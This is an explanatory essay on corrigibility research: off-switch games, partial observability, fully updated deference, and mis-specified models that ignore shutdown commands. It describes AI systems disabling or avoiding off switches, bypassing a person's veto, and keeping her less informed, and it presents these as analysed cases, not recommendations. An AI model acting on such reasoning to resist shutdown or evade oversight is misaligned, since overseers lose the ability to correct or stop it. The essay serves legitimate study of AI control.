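If an AI agent and a person disagreed about the billionth digit of pi, the agent could ignore her, because the digit follows from things it already knows and it is better at arithmetic. But suppose she has just promised a customer over the phone that the company will keep the old files until Friday. Nobody wrote the promise down, so the agent can't deduce it, however long it thinks.

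Information theory sets a limit on what thinking can do. For a fact $S$, evidence $O$ and any calculation $f$ on that evidence,

$$I(S; f(O)) \le I(S; O)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. A calculation can't get more information about a fact than the evidence contains, but a better reasoner gets closer to the limit. This applies to her warning too. An agent that has worked out that only four people have ever heard of the refund job learns more when she mentions it than an agent that hasn't.

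A person's words can help a more intelligent agent if she has seen something the agent hasn't, if she wants something it doesn't know about, or if it has made a mistake. Greater capability doesn't reduce these three gaps in the same way.

The agent learns what only she has seen mainly by getting more access, rather than by becoming more intelligent. If the company didn't record its phone calls, even a brilliant agent might only guess at the promise from the customer's next email, whereas a fairly stupid one could find it in a recording.

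Her goals are harder to infer from records. The agent can study years of her choices, but different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, so more observation doesn't always show which combination she has. Her goals also change, sometimes because of a conversation the agent didn't hear.

The agent's own mistakes don't necessarily get smaller as it becomes more capable. If it wrongly assumes that no month-end job reads the old files, better reasoning from that assumption only makes it more confident. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes overall because it can check its work more thoroughly, but the remaining mistakes will be those its own checks don't catch.

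### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision. The action is worth $U$ to her, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what $U$ is. She knows whether $U$ is positive or negative, so she lets the robot go ahead if it is positive and switches it off if it is negative.

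If the robot waits, the action goes ahead only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Acting immediately is worth $E[U]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0,

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that $U$ is 1 and a 40% chance that it is −1. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the person would stop the robot if $U$ is −1. Waiting is worth 0.4 more than acting, and this difference is the value of the information in her decision.

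This argument depends on how uncertain the robot is about $U$, not on how intelligent it is. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting is worth 0.98. It still has no reason to disable the switch, but it now gains only 0.01 by leaving the decision to her. If asking her took time worth even 0.02 to her, it should act without asking.

The result assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that its only goal is her good. It also assumes that she knows whether the action is good for her and never presses the wrong button. Finally, it assumes that there is only one decision and that her choice is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

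### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the case for a robot deferring to a person depends on the person's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch.

In the 60–40 example, suppose she makes the right decision with probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $0.6q - 0.4(1-q) = q - 0.4$, which beats acting only if $q$ is above 60%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, she has to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, the robot should defer only to someone who is right more often than its own best guess.

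The requirement is less strict when a mistake does more harm than a success does good. In the billing example, a safe deletion is worth 10 and a harmful one −100. At a 5% risk of harm, leaving the decision to the engineer beats running the command if she is right more than about 66% of the time, because her veto can prevent the larger loss. If the agent reduces the risk to 1%, she has to be right more than 91% of the time, and at 0.1%, more than 99%. If the agent keeps learning while her accuracy stays the same, it will eventually do better without her veto.

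For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the gain from waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets an action worth $U$ go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she tends to stop bad actions. The second is what it would expect to lose if the switch operated at random. If her choices had nothing to do with $U$, the first term would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

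Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful if its designer keeps it deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies. This is because the robot chooses best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, so it would be greatest in a capable system with many options.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a message at the start of the game. In their example, a robot learns how a woman likes her risotto from her comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, stick with her usual one, or ask her. Because her judgement is noisy, she may choose wrongly between two similar recipes, though she reliably rejects a terrible one.

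One can prove that a robot certain of a person's tastes should never consult her if she makes mistakes, because her answer could only spoil the right decision. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should consult her depends on how uncertain it is and how error-prone she is. If consulting her has any drawback, such as taking time, a robot that is certain shouldn't do it even if she is perfectly rational.

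The proof assumes only that the robot is certain, so it also covers a robot that is certain and wrong. Benavoli and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, giving a robot 30 noisy comparisons each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred to her. Three methods that kept a range of possible tastes, some more crudely than others, led to broadly similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even a rough account of uncertainty is better than none. In the billing example, an agent that stores "she prefers free disk space" as a plain fact loses its reason to listen to her.

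### When each side sees something different

The original game gives the person all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth the following to both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

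| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 she should say no, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work, and running it is worth −1 on average. On version 2.0 she should say yes, because running it is worth 2 on average. She has version 2.0 half the time, so always waiting is worth 1 on average.

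The best plan, worth 7/4, is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when it has modern code. The only difference is that legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where she would have blocked it because she couldn't rule out the dangerous kind. So even an AI that wants exactly what she wants and knows she is perfectly rational can have a reason to bypass her.

But it still needs her for the modern code. If it never asked, it could get at most 1/2, because it can't tell whether modern code will work or crash the computer. If they could tell each other everything, they would get 2.

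Garber and colleagues also describe the cases in which one side can safely make every decision. The AI's observation $O^A$ is redundant if, once the person's observation $O^H$ is known, it gives no further information about the state of the world $S$:

$$O^A \perp S \mid O^H$$

If the AI's observations are redundant, there is a best plan in which it always waits, and if the engineer's are redundant, there is one in which it never waits. One side's observations can be redundant even if the other side doesn't know everything. For example, an AI that has read every log the engineer has read might not know whether billing is safe, but if she has only those logs to go on, she can't correct a decision it makes from them.

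The state $S$ includes anything that affects how good the outcome is, including what she wants. An agent that has seen every file, message and log can still need her input if it doesn't know how much she minds a day without invoices. Garber and colleagues note that this is why deference works in the original game, where the robot observes nothing that the human doesn't, and the human also knows her own preferences.

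An agent can be more intelligent than a person without making her observations redundant, because redundancy depends on what evidence each of them has. More sensors and records might make her observations redundant, and Garber and colleagues expect powerful AIs to observe more of the world than people do. The theorem also assumes that the person and the agent draw the right conclusions from what they see. If the agent has misread a log that she read correctly, her objection is useful even though she has seen nothing that the agent hasn't.

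### More information can mean less waiting

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
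| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. She says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run type A without asking and wait only with type B, which is worth 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting.

With the full version number, she can allow type B on version 1.1 and block it on version 1.0, provided she knows that the code is type B. The AI can't tell her this directly, but if it asks only about type B, she can infer the type from being asked. She couldn't infer it if the AI waited for her decision every time.

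Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less, and messages have equally odd effects. When Garber and colleagues let the person and the AI send each other messages before acting, having more possible messages never made the best plan worse. If the person can tell the AI everything she has seen, it never needs to wait, and if the AI can tell her everything, it can always wait. Between these extremes, giving the AI one more possible message to send can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting, and giving the person fewer possible messages can also make it wait less.

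These results assume that she works out what the AI's silence or question implies, which many people wouldn't do. If she ignores that implication and decides only from what she sees herself, giving her more information can leave both of them worse off. An AI that wanted the best outcome for her could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

The games are small, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also keep several of the old assumptions, including a single round and no penalty for asking questions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) had shown that these assumptions are necessary for the main results of the original game. Still, the games refute the rule that a better-informed person always gives an AI more reason to wait. They also make it risky to judge a system by how often it asks permission.

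### Fully updated deference

The most important objection to relying on uncertainty came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who call it the problem of fully updated deference. They were objecting to the approach of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and his centre at Berkeley.

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it can learn something about $U$ from the person's decision. But it could also learn about $U$ by reading her messages, asking her questions and studying her past choices. Once it has learned everything it can, her decision to press the switch no longer changes its estimate, so it has no reason to let her switch it off. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist even earlier, since being switched off now would stop it from learning what she wants and acting on it later.

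In the 60–40 example, suppose she makes the right decision 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.5. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study her for a week, and reach a verdict that is right 95% of the time, which is worth 0.55. If it asked her afterwards and her mistakes were independent of its own, her answer would never change its decision. Even if it concluded that the action was good and she said no, it would still think the action was 76% likely to be good.

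If the robot's figures are right, she has no reason to object, because it is acting on her behalf and 0.55 is better for her than 0.5. The objection must also assume that the robot may learn everything it can and still be wrong about what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has something to learn from people, but no answer about colours will make it reconsider the paperclips, because it is already certain about those.

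One reply is that no system ever finishes updating. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single action may leave an observer unsure of a person's goal even if that person is almost perfectly rational. Suppose the engineer has one of two goals, which the agent initially considers equally likely. Under the first, objecting is her only best move. Under the second, objecting and asking for a delay are equally good, so she would object half the time however rational she is. If she objects, the agent should therefore raise the probability of the first goal to two thirds and no higher.

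This weakens the claim that a superior reasoner will know exactly what she wants, but it doesn't show that the agent should defer to her. The agent has a reason to wait only if it could learn something about her goal from her next decision. If she would say no under either goal, her refusal doesn't change the probability of either one. If nobody can reduce its uncertainty, the agent does best to average over the two goals and act as if that average were her known goal.

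A better reply is that the engineer keeps learning new things. She will have another phone call tomorrow, and what she wants on Friday may depend on it. An agent that had learned everything about her by Monday would still have a reason to ask her on Friday, unless it had also heard the call. This argument supports deferring to her on matters that change and that she sees first, but it gives much less support for deferring on her settled values, which an agent could study for years.

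### When the system's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an ordinary programming mistake can make a system ignore people before it has finished learning. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows which value $\theta$ has, but the AI thinks both are equally likely.

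In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the AI thinks the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and whatever it believes about $\theta$. In 5% of all cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, so the risky action yields −50. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, so the game isn't worth playing whatever the person does.

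Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. The AI interprets her order to shut down using the same faulty formula, by which continuing is better than shutting down whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. It thinks she would give the order only by mistake, so it learns nothing about $\theta$ from the order and continues.

Carey then considers an AI that a programmer has hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and then press the switch if the AI does something else. This yields 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the switch if it can, and the game then becomes a losing one again. Rewarding the AI for shutting down, so that it loses nothing by obeying, works if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off. It fails if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly better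 off, for example because it can use the switch's hardware for something else.

Freedman and Gleave answer that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but Carey's comparison still holds. The off-switch theorem depends on the AI's whole system of values and prior probabilities being right, while a hard-coded switch depends on one small module, which engineers can check much more thoroughly. The switch also exists for emergencies, when the larger system has probably already gone wrong.

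In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference a goal in itself. His system has separate scores for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The scores are strictly ranked, so no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. He claims to prove that such a system defers in the partially observable game, and extends the proof to several rounds.

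This avoids the problem of full updating, because the system's reason to defer no longer depends on learning anything. But in the file-deletion game, a system that always waited would get 1 when it could have got 7/4. Giving up 3/4 to keep a reliable switch may be sensible when the alternative is a small chance of a −50. However, the system would then stop for the engineer whether or not it learned anything from her words, so its deference doesn't show that she has something to teach it.

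### Disagreement as evidence

The engineer's disagreement can itself give the agent information. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

Suppose the agent and the engineer both started with a 5% chance that the deletion would break billing. The agent has since read some code and lowered its estimate to 1%. The engineer has seen something else and says 50%. If the agent trusts her to update correctly, it can infer how strong her evidence was, even if she can't explain it. Going from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. If her evidence is independent of the agent's, combining the two gives about 16%. She can do the same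 calculation, so they end up agreeing. With the values used earlier, the agent should run the command at 1% and leave the files alone at 16%.

As with the office rumour, the agent shouldn't combine the numbers like this if she got her 50% from a log it has already read. Two people can also agree without having shared everything they know. Suppose each tosses a coin and sees only their own. Both give a 50% chance that the coins match, and they can keep agreeing on this even though they would know the answer if they compared coins.

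Aumann's theorem is most useful here when the person and the AI keep disagreeing, because at least one of its conditions must then have failed. They may have started with different priors, which is likely when one learned about the world from a training set and the other from working in an office. One may be insincere, or not know what the other really thinks. Or one may have reasoned badly.

When the engineer objects to a deletion, a very capable agent will usually conclude that she reasoned badly, and it will usually be right. But it should leave some probability that its own analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, but the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 30%. The engineer would object to 50% of harmful deletions and 5% of safe ones. Her objection then raises the probability of a serious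 error from 2% to 7%, and the risk of harm to 6.6%. An agent that ruled out such errors would put the risk at 1% after the same objection.

Both figures are below the 9.1% at which the agent should stop. But a perfect test would be worth 6.6 to the agent that allows for errors and only 1 to the agent that doesn't, so if running the test lowers the payoff by 6, only the first agent should run it. Her objection is useful here even though she knows nothing about how the analysis went wrong. The agent in Carey's example couldn't have used it, because its beliefs didn't include the possibility that its formula had the wrong sign.

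### Options that people have no concepts for

So far, the engineer has understood the choice, because she knows what a deletion is and what it means for invoices to fail. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people may not understand the choices of a system that is as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. Such a system would have options that nobody has thought of, and human concepts might describe them poorly. Conitzer can't give examples of options that humans can't imagine, so he illustrates the problem with humans who serve ants.

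In one of his stories, the humans feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm, so they can't object. In another, the humans may only do things that ants would recognise. When a fungus infects the ants, the humans can lead the sick ones away but can't develop a medicine, and many colonies die.

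In the story closest to the off-switch game, humans are unsure what the ants want and try to find out. A council studies the ants' behaviour and decides that some would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council has given up asking the ants about such things. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to whether the ants would want this, since an ant that could understand the offer would have to be a very different creature.

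This challenges the assumption, common to all the off-switch games, that $U$ has a value for the option in question. The engineer's veto is informative because an outcome is good or bad for her and she has some idea which. If she has no preference about an option, and wouldn't acquire one without becoming a different kind of mind, her yes or no is evidence about how she reacted to the description, and even a more intelligent system can't infer from it a preference she doesn't have.

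The analogy may exaggerate the problem. Unlike ants, which can't learn what a fungus is, people can learn new concepts, ask for explanations and get help from other systems. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could follow a superintelligent system's reasoning with enough effort, but sees no good reason to be confident that they could. He also acknowledges that many researchers have less extreme systems in mind, such as one that is much faster than people or much better at engineering but has no options they couldn't understand. A person could still tell such a system a great deal.

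The engineer may understand some consequences of an option even if she can't understand the option itself. If a strange new way of running the company would also stop the invoices, she can say that she minds about the invoices. The agent can learn from that, but it can't learn from her how to judge the rest of the plan. Conitzer also describes one kind of superior system that would still depend on people because, although it understands physics and neuroscience far better than they do, it has no access to what it is like to be human. Every person has that access, though he leaves open how they could tell the system what it is like.
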